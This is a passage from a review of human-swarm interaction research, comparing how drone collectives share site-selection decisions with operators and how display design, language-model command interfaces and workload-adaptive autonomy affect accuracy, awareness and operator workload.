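The intervention counts are hard to reconcile with the other data. Every intervention is an abandon request, so interventions cannot outnumber abandon requests. But operators using M2 sent only 0.09 abandon requests per decision, or about one in twelve decisions, while the intervention count is 2.21. The mismatch is larger for M1. The intervention counts may include parts of the trials that the per-decision figures leave out, and Roundtree and colleagues say that they could not match interventions to particular decisions. The difference between M1 and M2 may be real, but the absolute numbers are doubtful.

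An intervention can also be a mistake. Roundtree and colleagues found that 44% of the sites that operators abandoned with M2 were the best ones available, compared with 21% with M3. Choosing one of four sites at random would mean abandoning the best one 25% of the time. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that misunderstanding or poor awareness was the cause. Some of these requests may have been deliberate, though, since an operator might have one collective abandon a good site to keep it free for another.

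In M1's difficult decisions, teams were more often right when operators sent requests at a higher rate (a correlation of 0.58), and the link was stronger for investigate requests (0.62). But for M2, Cody and colleagues found no link between the overall request rate and success. They interpret this as fault tolerance, meaning that M2 teams keep doing well when the operator's behaviour changes.

A missing correlation is weak evidence that the requests didn't help, because the operators chose when to send them. If they sent more to collectives that were heading for the wrong site, the correlation could be close to zero even if the requests helped. When Roundtree and colleagues counted investigate requests per decision, they did find a weak correlation with success in M2's difficult decisions (0.20).

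Removing the operator lowers success on difficult decisions by 49 percentage points for M1 and 17 for M2. An M3 collective would make no decision at all without an operator. M2 therefore needs an operator much less than M1 does, but it still benefits from one.

### When the operator makes every decision

M3 teams had the highest success rate, 4.5 points above M2 teams. Cody and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Roundtree and colleagues, who studied the same 28 people, found a significant difference for decisions overall, but not for easy or difficult decisions separately.

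The two results conflict less than they seem to. M2 teams were right in 297 of 336 decisions and M3 teams in 312. A simple test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Cody and colleagues compared five groups at once, so a pair had to differ more to count as significant. The evidence for M3's advantage is weak, and since teams used M3 last, practice could explain an advantage of this size.

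M3's extra accuracy, if it is real, takes a lot of time and effort. While all four collectives were deciding, operators sent a request about every 13 seconds with M3 and every 25 seconds with M2. M3 decisions also took more than a minute longer on average. Operators' slowness to confirm a choice explains only part of the delay, since they sent the decide request an average of 34 seconds after a site reached 30% support. The rest of the 5.3 minutes went into searching, building up support by hand and flying to the site.

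A second group of 28 people, at Oregon State University, did the M2 and M3 trials with a display that showed every drone instead of a summary of each collective. Success rates were again similar, at 75.0% with M2 and 75.3% with M3. M2 was again faster (4.32 minutes against 5.67) and again needed fewer interventions (1.5 against 3.75).

In the second group, however, the operators hardly improved on M2 alone, which had a success rate of 74.6%. On difficult decisions they reached 66%, compared with 64% for M2 alone. They sent about as many requests as the first group. A human operator therefore may not help much, even with the same collectives and the same three requests. The two groups came from different universities, but the display is the more likely reason for the gap.

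### Workload and the order of the trials

Sharing decisions with the collectives halved the number of requests, so it might seem to reduce the operator's workload. The questionnaires give no support for this. The overall NASA Task Load Index score was 58.3 for M1, 57.1 for M2 and 50.6 for M3, and the differences were not significant. Two of the six scales did differ:

| Weighted score (maximum 33.3) | M1 | M2 | M3 |
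|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 22.2 | 23.6 | 16.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.6 | 10.9 | 7.5 |

Mental demand and time pressure were higher when people shared decisions with the collectives. Cody and colleagues suggest that operators had to think about what the collectives were doing as well as the sites, and felt they had to act before a collective made its own choice. An M3 collective would wait as long as the operator needed.

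But every operator used M3 last, after about forty minutes with the same map, the same requests and the same kind of problem. That practice could easily have made the task feel less demanding, as Cody and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of practice.

The second group's results are also inconclusive. Mental demand was almost the same with M2 (19.3) and M3 (18.3). This group also did M3 last, after only one other trial, so it had less practice beforehand. Physical demand was higher with M3 (6.1 against 1.7) and frustration was lower (3.8 against 7.4).

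Operators also seem to have been busier with M3 than their ratings suggest. Roundtree and colleagues report that the first group was in the middle of an action 67% of the time when the regular awareness questions came up with M3, and 47% of the time with M2. Sending many simple requests may keep an operator busy without feeling mentally demanding. A designer therefore needs to decide which kind of load matters, because an operator who is constantly clicking has little time for anything else, even if each click is easy.

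A single questionnaire per trial also cannot show whether difficult decisions were more demanding than easy ones. This matters most for M1, where the operator's job changed sharply from watching the collectives on easy decisions to correcting them on difficult ones.

### Predicting what a collective will do

The operators answered between 85% and 90% of the awareness questions correctly with each model, and the overall differences were not significant. They perceived and understood the situation about equally well with all three models. Their scores differed only on questions about what would happen next, such as which collective would decide first. They answered 79% of these correctly with M1, 90% with M2 and 77% with M3.

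M2 may have led because it is slower than M1, which gives the operator more time to follow each collective, and because it requires fewer requests than M3. Roundtree and colleagues add that M2 behaves as operators expect, because its drones tend to favour the most valuable site. M1's drift towards nearby sites would be harder to anticipate.

M2's lead over M1 is small in absolute terms, roughly one more right answer for every three operators, because each operator answered only about three prediction questions per model. In the second group, M2 also scored higher than M3 on these questions (65% against 52%), but the difference was not significant.

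Operators rated their own awareness similarly across the three models. After each trial, they also rated how well the collectives chose sites, giving similar average scores of 5.1 for M1, 5.5 for M2 and 5.8 for M3 on a seven-point scale. M1's score is only a little lower than the others, even though M1 gets 93% of difficult decisions wrong by itself.

The operators also ranked the three models at the end of the session. The published rankings are too regular to trust. All 28 operators ranked M3 last for responsiveness, second for performance and first for ease of understanding, and on each question they split exactly 14 to 14 over the order of M1 and M2. An error linked to trial order could produce this pattern, but it is hard to see how 28 independent opinions could. Roundtree and colleagues, working from the same averages, describe M3 as the most responsive model, although its score is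 the worst possible on the stated scale.

### How far the results reach

The operators were mostly students and graduates with five minutes of practice per trial. Professionals might use the requests better, particularly with M1, where skill seemed to matter most.

The statistical tests treat all 336 decisions per model as independent, but 28 people made twelve each, and decisions by the same person tend to be similar. If the correlation between one person's decisions were 0.1, the 336 decisions would carry only as much information as about 160 independent ones. The 25-point gap between M1 and M2 on difficult decisions would still be clearly significant after this correction, but the 4.5-point gap between M2 and M3 overall would not be significant.

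The decisions became easier as a trial went on because each site disappeared once a collective occupied it, and no new one replaced it. Some collectives had only three sites to choose from in their second decision. This probably raised the success rates, but it affected all the models.

The experiments idealised the operator's link to the hubs as well as the drones. The link never failed, and the estimates on the map were close to the true values. Operators in a real disaster zone could expect late, missing or misleading information. Ashcraft and colleagues showed how much a wrong map changes the results for a single swarm, but nobody has run that test with four collectives at once.

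The operators also knew only what the drones had reported. Crandall and colleagues wanted a person in the loop largely because people can pass on information that robots' sensors miss, which the operators in this experiment could not do. Their advantage was seeing all the estimates side by side, whereas each drone knew only its own estimate and what it heard in the hub. A program with access to the same map could also compare the estimates and send the requests, but no such program was tested. The results therefore show that a central overview improves a collective's choices, but not that a person is needed to provide it.

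### Experiments since 2021

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of all three models with new operators. By February 2025, the publisher's database listed nine works that cite the journal version, *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection*, and none is titled as a replication.

More recent studies mostly examine other kinds of teamwork. Wattearachchi and colleagues, for example, had operators guide one swarm to one target. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers, only three of them with professional expertise, planned a swarm's tasks with a language model. They showed fewer physiological signs of strain when the swarm could carry out a sequence of tasks without them, and more when a sequence failed and they had to work out a new one with the model. This fits the idea that stepping in is more stressful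 than watching, but the volunteers were planning tasks rather than making simultaneous choices between sites.

*Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations* (Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams, 2024) is the closest extension and comes from the same laboratory as the second group. In this study, 25 people supervised four collectives of 200 drones using two redesigned displays. The participants were older, with an average age of 37. The decisions were also harder, because every collective always had at least four sites to choose from and a difficult trial stayed difficult throughout. The study had no M1 or M3 condition, so it cannot confirm the differences between the models.

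| | M2 teams, 2020 | First new display, 2024 | Second new display, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all decisions | 88.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Success rate, difficult decisions | 81.4% | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Mean decision time | 4.0 min | 4.4 min | 4.4 min |
| Requests per decision | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of abandoned sites that were the best available | 44% | 7% | 13% |

(The requests are averages over decisions in which the operator sent at least one.)

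The success rates are close to those of 2020, which suggests that a person working with collectives of this kind can reproduce a rate of nearly 90%. Because the decisions were harder, matching the earlier result may be an improvement. Participants answered only about 64% of the awareness questions correctly, compared with 90% in 2020, but Bhagat Smith and colleagues had also made the questions harder.

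The operators took a much larger part in the decisions than earlier operators had. They sent about twice as many requests, and Bhagat Smith and colleagues report that each investigate request affects 20 drones, while Cody and colleagues report ten. With three or more investigate requests per decision, an operator would have directed 60 to 70 drones to a site, about a third of the collective, compared with about 18 drones in the 2020 trials with M2.

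## Experiments on what the operator sees and how instructions are given

An operator who cannot tell which site a collective is likely to choose cannot judge when to step in. They may overrule a collective that was about to choose well, or fail to correct one that is settling on a poor site. The display therefore affects whether the operator or the collective makes a decision in practice, whatever division the designer intended. In the experiments with four collectives, operators improved M2's choices much more when they saw a summary of each collective than when they saw every drone.

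### Three levels of transparency

Many designers use a scheme by Chen and colleagues that divides transparency into three levels, modelled on Endsley's levels of situational awareness. A level 1 display shows what the system is doing, level 2 adds why, and level 3 adds what will probably happen next.

For a collective using M1, level 1 might be knowing that 50 drones support site B and 20 support site A. Level 2 would be understanding that B's supporters return more often because B is closer, and level 3 would be predicting that the collective will probably commit to B within a minute. An operator who sees only the two counts could think B leads because it is the better site.

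Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, define transparency more broadly, as providing information that is easy to use, so that people understand a system's intentions, plans and reasoning. They infer transparency from how well operators answer questions, use the interface and perform the task, rather than measuring it directly.

### Every drone, or one box per collective

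The individual display shows all 800 drones as moving dots on the map. Uncommitted drones are yellow, those supporting a site are green, and those that have committed or are moving to a new hub are blue. The brightness of a site's green icon depends on the site's value.

The abstract display shows each collective as a box instead of showing its individual drones. The box has four quarters, one for each state, and a quarter brightens as more drones enter that state. Each site is a square. Its upper half shows the site's value in green, and its lower half shows in blue how much support the site has from the collective that supports it most. A blue outline marks 30% support and turns green when the collective starts to move to the site.

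On both displays, the operator can open windows with exact figures. Neither display explains why a collective favours a site or forecasts its choice, so both leave most of levels 2 and 3 to the operator. On the individual display, the operator can see supporters form streams between the hub and a site, which gives a hint of what the collective will choose.

Thirty-three people at Oregon State University used the individual display, and the team excluded five of them, four because the software failed and one because of an inconsistent procedure, which left 28. The 28 people who used the abstract display were Cody and colleagues' operators, from Vanderbilt University. The team's second paper of 2020, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, adds the M3 trials of the same 56 people, so the two papers amount to one experiment.

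| | M2, individual | M2, abstract | p | M3, individual | M3, abstract | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all decisions | 75.0% | 88.4% | <0.001 | 75.3% | 92.9% | <0.001 |
| Success rate, difficult decisions | 66.2% | 81.4% | <0.01 | 60.6% | 88.5% | <0.01 |
| Mean decision time | 4.32 min | 3.97 min | 0.03 | 5.67 min | 5.32 min | not significant |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 65.3% | 89.9% | <0.001 | 68.2% | 87.2% | <0.001 |
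| Overall workload (0–100) | 62.1 | 57.1 | not significant | 60.4 | 50.6 | 0.04 |
| Interventions per operator | 1.50 | 2.21 | not significant | 3.75 | 5.00 | not significant |
| Time from 30% support to decide request | 41 s | 39 s | not significant | 36 s | 34 s | not significant |

The abstract display was better for accuracy and awareness with both models. Its users also made M2 decisions about 20 seconds faster.

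The success rate makes the mistakes look worse than they were, because choosing the second-best site counts as a failure. With M2, the sites that teams chose had an average value of 90.3 on the individual display and 92.1 on the abstract one, on a scale where the worst site scored 67. That difference was not significant. With M3, the averages were 89.5 and 92.2, and the difference was significant.

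Roundtree and colleagues also report that people using the individual display had significantly higher success rates than M2 collectives alone, although the averages are almost the same, at 75.0% and 73.7%. The test compared single human decisions, each scored 0 or 100, with what appear to be averages over ten simulation runs. Such different distributions can produce a significant result even when their averages match. The operators were faster than M2 alone, which took 4.80 minutes.

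### Did the display cause the difference?

The team did not assign people to the displays at random, and the Vanderbilt group had more practice, which favours the abstract display. Half of the Vanderbilt group had already completed a trial with M1 when they began M2, and all of them had done one more trial than the Oregon State group before M3.

Differences in ability would, if anything, have narrowed the gap between the groups. The Oregon State group scored slightly higher on the mental rotation test (12.4 against 10.9 out of 24), and its members rated themselves more proficient at video games. The display is still the most plausible cause of a gap this wide, but because of the practice effect, the true gap is probably smaller than the table suggests.

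With M2, people using the abstract display answered more awareness questions correctly than people using the individual display. The gap was largest on the simplest questions, which asked what was happening (92% versus 59%). It was smaller for prediction (90% versus 65%) and understanding (88% versus 72%). All three differences were significant.

The measurements do not support clutter as the explanation for this. The 800 dots covered only 2.5% of the screen, about as much as one and a half information windows. The abstract display was slightly more cluttered overall, because its users kept more windows open. With M2, they had the window for the site they eventually chose open for 31% of the decision, compared with 22% on the individual display. More than half of the awareness questions were about figures shown in those windows, so keeping them open may have directly raised these users' scores.

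Area is a crude measure of clutter, however, because looking at a still window is different from watching hundreds of moving dots. The dots could also mislead operators. When a hub moved, a few drones sometimes got lost and kept flying to a site that the operator had told the collective to abandon. An operator who saw them could reasonably conclude that the order had failed and send it again.

On the individual display, people who did better on the mental rotation test, a measure of spatial ability, also answered slightly more awareness questions correctly (correlations of 0.15 to 0.27). The team found no such link on the abstract display and concluded that the abstract display suits people with a wider range of abilities. But most people using it answered about 90% of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for a correlation to appear. Cody and colleagues did find a link between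 spatial ability and success on difficult decisions with M1 on the same abstract display.

### Better decisions without earlier intervention

Operators using the abstract display probably had an advantage because they chose the right site to support. There is little sign that the display helped them notice trouble sooner, which should have made them step in more often or more quickly. The differences in interventions were not significant, and operators on both displays took about 40 seconds to send a decide request once an M2 collective had reached 30% support. With M2, operators using the abstract display did send decide requests more often (in about half of decisions, against 38%) and sent slightly fewer investigate requests.

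They were no better at using the abandon request. With M2, 44% of the sites they abandoned were the best available, compared with 32% on the individual display, but this difference was not significant either. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that a site's value was harder to see when it filled only half of the icon. Operators rarely abandoned sites with M2, so these percentages are based on few requests.

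### How the model and the display interacted

On difficult decisions, M3 did better than M2 with the abstract display (88.5% against 81.4%), but M2 did better with the individual display (66.2% against 60.6%). An M3 collective does not deliberate, so it cannot compensate for an operator who misreads the map, whereas an M2 collective may still find the best site by itself.

The reversal is plausible but not established. Neither gap between the models was significant, and the team did not test the reversal itself. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the reversal, without accounting for each person having made several of the decisions.

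The number of requests also depended on the combination. With M3, operators sent 8.7 investigate requests per decision on the individual display and 4.7 on the abstract one. Six are enough to make a decide request possible, but only the abstract display then outlines the site in blue, so people using the individual display may have kept adding drones to be sure. The extra clicking may also explain why they rated physical demand higher (6.1 against 1.8).

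Frustration followed a different pattern. It was higher with M2 than with M3 on the individual display but lower on the abstract one (4.7 against 7.1), although the second difference was not significant. Operators may find it more frustrating to watch hundreds of drones drift towards the wrong site than to see a box change brightness.

The other workload results are mixed. With M2, mental demand was significantly higher on the abstract display, although overall workload was not. People using the individual display scored higher on the scale for their own performance (10.7 against 5.1), which the team interprets as a better opinion of how they had done. On the standard questionnaire, however, a high score on that scale means people thought they had done badly, which fits their lower success rate.

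Roundtree and colleagues expected M2 with the abstract display to perform best, because each had done well in its own study. That combination was the fastest, but M3 with the abstract display was the most accurate and had the lowest workload score, and M2 with the individual display needed the fewest interventions. The team concludes that designers cannot choose a model and a display separately and assume they will work well together.

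### Judging a swarm as one of its members

An operator's impression of a swarm can also influence when they step in. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* examines how people form that impression, first by watching a swarm and then by taking part in one. Ten simulated robots had to find a circular target area in a square arena and gather inside it. A robot that found the area broadcast the area's location to nearby robots for a set time, then went there.

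The team varied the robots' speed, the distance they kept from one another and the length of the broadcast. Five levels of each gave 125 different swarms. In the first study, 90 online participants each watched 15 swarms and rated them from 1 to 7 for warmth (how friendly or cooperative they seemed), competence and how much they would like them as a team.

Swarms that broadcast for longer seemed warmer, and swarms that spread out more seemed more competent. Both effects were modest: increasing the broadcast from 0 to 16 seconds raised warmth ratings by about 0.7 points, and increasing the separation from 4 to 36 centimetres raised competence ratings by about 0.6 points. Speed changed how long the swarms took to finish but had no detectable effect on how competent they seemed.

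People's preferences followed their impressions of the swarm more closely than its performance. On a common scale, the effect on preference was 0.92 for competence, 0.74 for warmth and 0.12 for the time the swarm took. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the same person rated competence, warmth and preference after watching each swarm, and a generally good impression would raise all three ratings.

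In the second study, 16 people in a laboratory each controlled one of the ten robots, including deciding when it should stop sharing the target's location and go there. Each person played 20 rounds of up to 60 seconds and earned a 50 pence bonus for each success. The team used swarms that had scored high or low for warmth and competence in the first study, and the new ratings broadly followed the same pattern.

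Ratings seemed to move towards the middle when people took part instead of observing. Swarms that observers had rated highly on both qualities scored lower, and those they had rated poorly on both scored higher. The team attributes this to involvement, but choosing swarms for their extreme scores could produce the same result. Only about eleven people had rated each swarm in the first study, so some extreme scores were partly luck, and a new group would probably give less extreme ones.

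Participants did not rate their preference in the second study, so the finding that impressions matter more than speed comes only from observers. The two studies show that people can form a firm opinion of a swarm on weak evidence. Neither study let people overrule the swarm, so they do not show that such opinions lead operators to step in at the wrong time.

### Instructions in ordinary language

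Changing how people give instructions can reduce workload without changing what they see. In the herding experiment in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, people scored 9.66 for workload on a 21-point scale when they gave commands to a virtual helper robot and 11.87 when they steered it with a joystick, a clearly significant difference. Language models extend this idea by letting operators state what they want in their own words.

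Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, tested a language-model interface with ten drone operators, including three experts and three novices. Each operator used four interfaces in ten simulated disaster scenes, for 400 trials. They finished about 64% faster with the language model than with conventional command interfaces, their workload scores were 43% lower, and their success rate was 7% higher.

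With only three drones, each with its own role, the system was not a collective. The conventional method was also laborious, since the operator had to look up coordinates, plan routes and set up sensors. A language model can save much less work for an operator who can influence a collective with a few clicks.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* reports similar gains for planning a swarm's tasks. The average number of interactions fell from 3.49 to 0.79, and workload on the questionnaire fell by 49% compared with manual planning. Physiological measurements, including heart rate, showed a drop of about 11% in mental workload. The two percentages are not on the same scale, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the questionnaire alone.

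### The error that translation adds

A click on a map identifies a site without interpretation, but operators can still make mistakes. Those using the individual display often confused the collectives' Roman numerals with the sites' ordinary numbers. A spoken instruction must also pass through speech recognition and a language model, and either can turn it into a different but valid order.

In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They generated commands by computer, had synthetic voices speak them in 11 accents, and added background noise to one set of recordings. A small language model then turned each transcript into an action, such as "inspect" or "land", and a target, such as "drone two" or "team red". In one version, the model also had rules for correcting words that sound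 alike, such as "too" for "two" or "read" for "red".

| Correctly interpreted | Clean audio | Clean audio, with correction | Noisy audio | Noisy audio, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 84.8% | 91.5% | 76.0% | 84.6% |
| Target | 57.4% | 75.4% | 51.3% | 70.4% |
| Both | 50.6% | 70.5% | 42.5% | 62.9% |

Even in the best case, the system got three commands in ten wrong. It misidentified the target more often than the action, which is a particular problem for an operator with several collectives. The M2 operators in the four-collective experiment each sent about 29 requests over twelve decisions. At the error rate for noisy audio with correction, the system would have misidentified the action or target in about 11 of them. However, the team deliberately made the test harsh by removing the target from some commands and altering others to imitate mistakes.

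To catch errors, the software acts immediately only if the model's confidence is high. Otherwise it asks the operator to confirm or repeat the command, and it always asks before critical actions such as aborting a mission. The model's confidence drops by at least 0.1 whenever it has had to correct a word. The confidence check catches errors only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. Ameri and colleagues point out that a system becomes unusable if it asks too often. For an operator with four collectives, every confirmation uses time that another collective may need.

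Other designs add more checks between the operator's instructions and the robots. *CommandSwarm* (2026) describes a system that screens each command for safety, limits the language model to a list of permitted behaviours and runs its output through a conventional program that rejects anything malformed. Temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "search the school before the hospital", lets software check that a swarm is following its plan. These checks can block impossible or forbidden actions, but a plan can pass them all and still be wrong if the model has written "school" where the operator meant "hospital".

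Only the operator can catch the language model's misunderstanding of a request. Ji and colleagues therefore show the operator a summary of each plan, the reasoning behind it and the code, and carry out nothing without approval. Their claim that this completely removes the risk of language model errors during execution is too strong, because an operator in a hurry can approve a plan after reading only the summary, which comes from the same model that may have misunderstood the request.

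### When the task changes

All of these experiments keep the task fixed and change the interface. They can show how an interface affects accuracy, speed and workload if the people in each condition are comparable, but not whether the same interface will be better for another task. Earlier work that Roundtree and colleagues review suggests it may not be. Abstract displays did worse than displays of individual robots when people steered a swarm to a goal while avoiding certain areas, but did as well or better when people had to recognise a group's structure or when bandwidth varied.

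The site-selection experiment also gave the individual display information that real collectives might not be able to supply. Requests went only through the hubs, yet operators saw every drone in flight, which at ten updates per second required 8,000 drone positions every second. A real display might have to show where drones were when they last reported, so an operator could see a stream of drones supporting a site they no longer supported. The abstract display would need far less data, but its counts could also be out of date. Roundtree and colleagues call for tests with delayed and inaccurate information, which would show whether the abstract display's advantage holds outside the simulator.

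## Experiments on operator workload and on shifting autonomy to relieve it

The display experiments kept the number of robots fixed. In a real mission, robots break down, leave to recharge or join from elsewhere, so the amount an operator has to watch can change within seconds. Designers need to know how people respond to such changes if they want software to take on more of the work when an operator is overloaded.

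### When the swarm grows or shrinks

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in flight. The drones came in four colours, and one vanished partway through each clip. Participants then named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, whose size stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, whose size changed by up to 16.

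The team compared each workload rating with the ratings for swarms of the same size that had not just changed. People rated their workload the same or higher after the swarm shrank slightly, and the same or lower after it grew slightly. Both effects disappeared when the swarm's size changed by eight drones or more.

Hunt and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to effort left over from the larger swarm, and the lower ones to a gradual rise that gives people time to adapt. A simpler explanation is that people partly repeat their previous rating. Suppose that twelve drones deserve a 4 and ten deserve a 3, and that a person always answers halfway between the previous rating and the deserved one. Going from twelve drones to ten then gives 3.5 instead of 3, which looks like leftover effort, and going from ten to twelve gives 3.5 instead of 4, which looks like adaptation. After a large change,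 the difference may be too obvious for people to repeat themselves.

The team's explanation is that large changes shock people into a mental reset. Participants did describe large changes as surprising or panic-inducing. But the team originally hypothesized that larger changes would push ratings further from the baseline, and the ratings moved closer to it. No separate measurement shows that a reset occurred.

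Compared with an unchanged swarm of the same size, people named the right colour less often when the swarm grew by eight drones and more often when it shrank by eight. Their workload ratings showed no such pattern, so software that relied on the ratings alone would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots a few at a time and using larger changes to clear any leftover effort. If this held for decisions too, software relieving an overloaded operator would do better to take over two collectives at once than one after the other. But the experiments measured only how well people monitor a swarm, which software can mostly do for them, and participants made no decisions. A few seconds of extra drones are also a much lighter load than several minutes with four collectives.

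### Handing over the movements but not the goal

The herding experiment in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* tested the effect of permanently giving a machine part of the work. Each of the 24 participants used both a joystick and commands. With each method, they had 90 seconds to pen a flock that stayed close together and 90 seconds to pen one that scattered easily.

On average, people penned about 20 of the 25 animals with the commands and 10 with the joystick, and the commands lowered their workload. They penned more animals from the tight flock than from the loose one, but their workload did not differ significantly between the two. As with Hunt's clips, a task could become harder without people reporting more effort.

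Yadav, Jörg and Jain had expected the commands to help most with the loose flock. They found no significant evidence of this (interaction p = 0.133), but still describe the joystick as more sensitive to how the flock behaves. Part of the drop in workload may also come from people doing better at the task, since they rate their own performance on one of the six scales in the score.

Ten of the 24 people preferred the joystick, even though joystick users penned half as many animals on average. One wanted control over the helper at all times. Another liked the commands but found the helper's arcs around the flock sometimes too tight, and asked for a button to adjust them. When asked for their ideal controls, 14 people described a mix of commands and direct steering. Operators may therefore accept extra work to keep fine control, and may be annoyed by a system that removes it to reduce their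 workload.

Because people kept control of the goal and the tactics, the experiment supports handing over execution but provides little evidence about handing over a choice between sites.

### A loop that measures the operator

In system-adjusted autonomy, software decides when the operator needs relief. It works as a loop:

1. Measure the operator, for example through brain activity, heart rate, eye movements or the rate of requests.
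2. Infer whether the operator is overloaded, or trusts the swarm too much or too little.
3. Change how much of the work the machine does.
4. Tell the operator about the change, then measure again.

If the software misreads the signs, it takes decisions away from a person who was coping well.

Operators fill in workload questionnaires after a task, so the answers can't be used to adjust autonomy during it. *Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* (Abioye, Landowska and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring workload from blood flow in the brain instead. The method shines near-infrared light into the head and detects changes in oxygen-rich blood, which increases in areas that are working harder. It tolerates movement better than measuring the brain's electrical activity.

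The team tested the equipment on only one person, one of its own members, who directed simulated drones both by assigning individual drones to individual tasks and by assigning clusters of drones to clusters of tasks on a heatmap. The measurements showed a trend towards more activity in a part of the frontal cortex involved in working memory and decisions. The team wanted to find out which interface was more demanding, but reports only that both required mental effort. It also proposed an interface that would adapt to these readings, but left building and testing the complete loop for later.

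Abioye and colleagues report that movement and changing light can distort the brain signal outside a laboratory. People's brains also respond differently, so the software must be calibrated for each operator, which takes time that a rescue team may not have. Privacy concerns made ethical approval difficult, so the researchers tested only one member of their own team.

A review by Hirshfield, Wickens and colleagues (2023) is more encouraging about the signal itself. They looked for studies that could show whether blood-flow measurements distinguish high load from low load and one type of load from another. The type matters because the remedy depends on it; a simpler map does not help an operator overloaded with radio messages. Only a few studies were suitable for judging this in complex, realistic tasks, but in those, the signal followed the level of load.

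The cause of the workload also matters. *Exploring human-swarm interaction dynamics in cyber-physical systems* (2024) found that brain measurements, particularly of mental workload, were related to how far a swarm complied with its operator. Feedback and the operator's expertise also affected both brain and eye measurements. A high workload reading could therefore mean that the operator has too much to do or is new to the job, or that the swarm isn't complying. In the last case, giving the swarm more autonomy would probably make things worse.

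### Robots that adapt in real time

Some experiments have used real-time workload estimates to adapt the system to the operator, though with small teams or single operators rather than collectives. *SAHRTA* (Heard and Adams, 2020) presents a system that estimates cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech workload in real time and predicts how well the person will perform. It uses the estimates and the prediction to choose a level of autonomy or a way of interacting. The system improved overall performance in an expanded version of NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in which one person handles several tasks at once.

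Aygun, Fu and colleagues adapted robots' behavior to people's pupil size in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they respond much more strongly to light. Each participant first watched a screen in a virtual reality headset go from black to white in steps, so that the software could learn how their pupils reacted to brightness and subtract that reaction later. The researchers then used a five-minute trial that grew steadily harder to set each person's threshold at two standard deviations above their average signal.

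In the main task, two people and two robots looked after a simulated space station. The people marked rock formations on a map and helped the robots repair damaged power tubes. For each repair, a person had to switch the tube off, a robot had to fix it, and a person had to switch it on again. Normally, the robots patrolled the station and announced only which wing contained a damaged tube. Every 30 seconds, the software checked whether either person had crossed their threshold. If so, a robot that found a damaged tube named the exact tube, waited beside it and reminded the people to come.

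| Average per ten-minute trial | Robots that did not adapt | Robots that adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.46 | 8.54 |
| Tubes permanently broken | 12.23 | 9.23 |
| Final health of the station | 37.08 | 47.92 |
| Correct marks on the map | 16.62 | 20.23 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, but the difference in map marks was not. The results come from 13 of the 24 pairs who took part. Technical problems ruined eight trials, and the team excluded three more pairs because neither person crossed the threshold, so the robots never adapted.

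It's less clear that measuring workload caused the improvement. The robots spent 80% of their time in the helpful mode, while in the three excluded pairs they never entered it. A trigger that is nearly always on for some teams and never on for others does little to identify moments of overload. The helpful mode also gave people better information, and a robot could name the exact tube all the time with no downside. A fairer comparison would give a second group the same help for the same share of the time, but at moments unrelated to their pupil measurements.

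Aygun and colleagues argue that permanent help would do worse, because a robot waiting beside one tube can't find others. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also report no comparison of workload between the two conditions, so the experiment shows that the team did better but not whether anyone felt less burdened.

### The case for mixed initiative, and the objection

In 2018, Hussein and Abbass argued for mixed initiative, in which both the operator and the machine can propose adjustments to the level of autonomy. In their view, a fixed level cannot respond to changes, and over time it can make operators complacent and erode their skills. Mixed initiative should also avoid the drawbacks of leaving every adjustment to the operator or to the machine.

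The evidence comes mainly from air traffic control. In an experiment by Hilburn, automation that responded to the controller's workload helped most with mental workload, because it prevented both overload in heavy traffic and boredom in light traffic. In another, by Abbass and colleagues, participants found the task simpler and thought they did better when brain signals alone triggered the automation than when task complexity did, alone or together with brain signals.

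The main objection is that autonomy lowers the operator's awareness. Hussein and Abbass cite an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates but knew less about what the team was doing as autonomy increased. This becomes a problem when the machine hands the task back. An operator who gets Collective II back after two minutes must find out which sites it has discovered, which one it favours and how close it is to a quorum, perhaps with less than a minute left to influence it. Hussein and Abbass warn that this effort can cancel out the reduction in workload.

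In one study, raising the workload threshold for automation gave the operator more to do. It made the operator more aware of the situation in some tasks but not in others, so keeping operators busy doesn't guarantee that they stay informed.

The experiment with 28 operators and four collectives also counts against a simple version of the objection, because operators predicted events best with M2, which made many of the decisions itself. What the operator can see and anticipate may matter more than how much the machine does on its own.

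Work on "performative autonomy", in which a robot deliberately acts less autonomous than it is, supports this. For example, the robot may ask about something it could settle alone. Bezerra, Smith and colleagues (2025) report that in earlier studies this strategy raised people's awareness without adding much to their workload. However, the robots in those studies stayed at one level of autonomy throughout each interaction, so the results do not show what happens to awareness when the level changes, which is when Hussein and Abbass expect problems.

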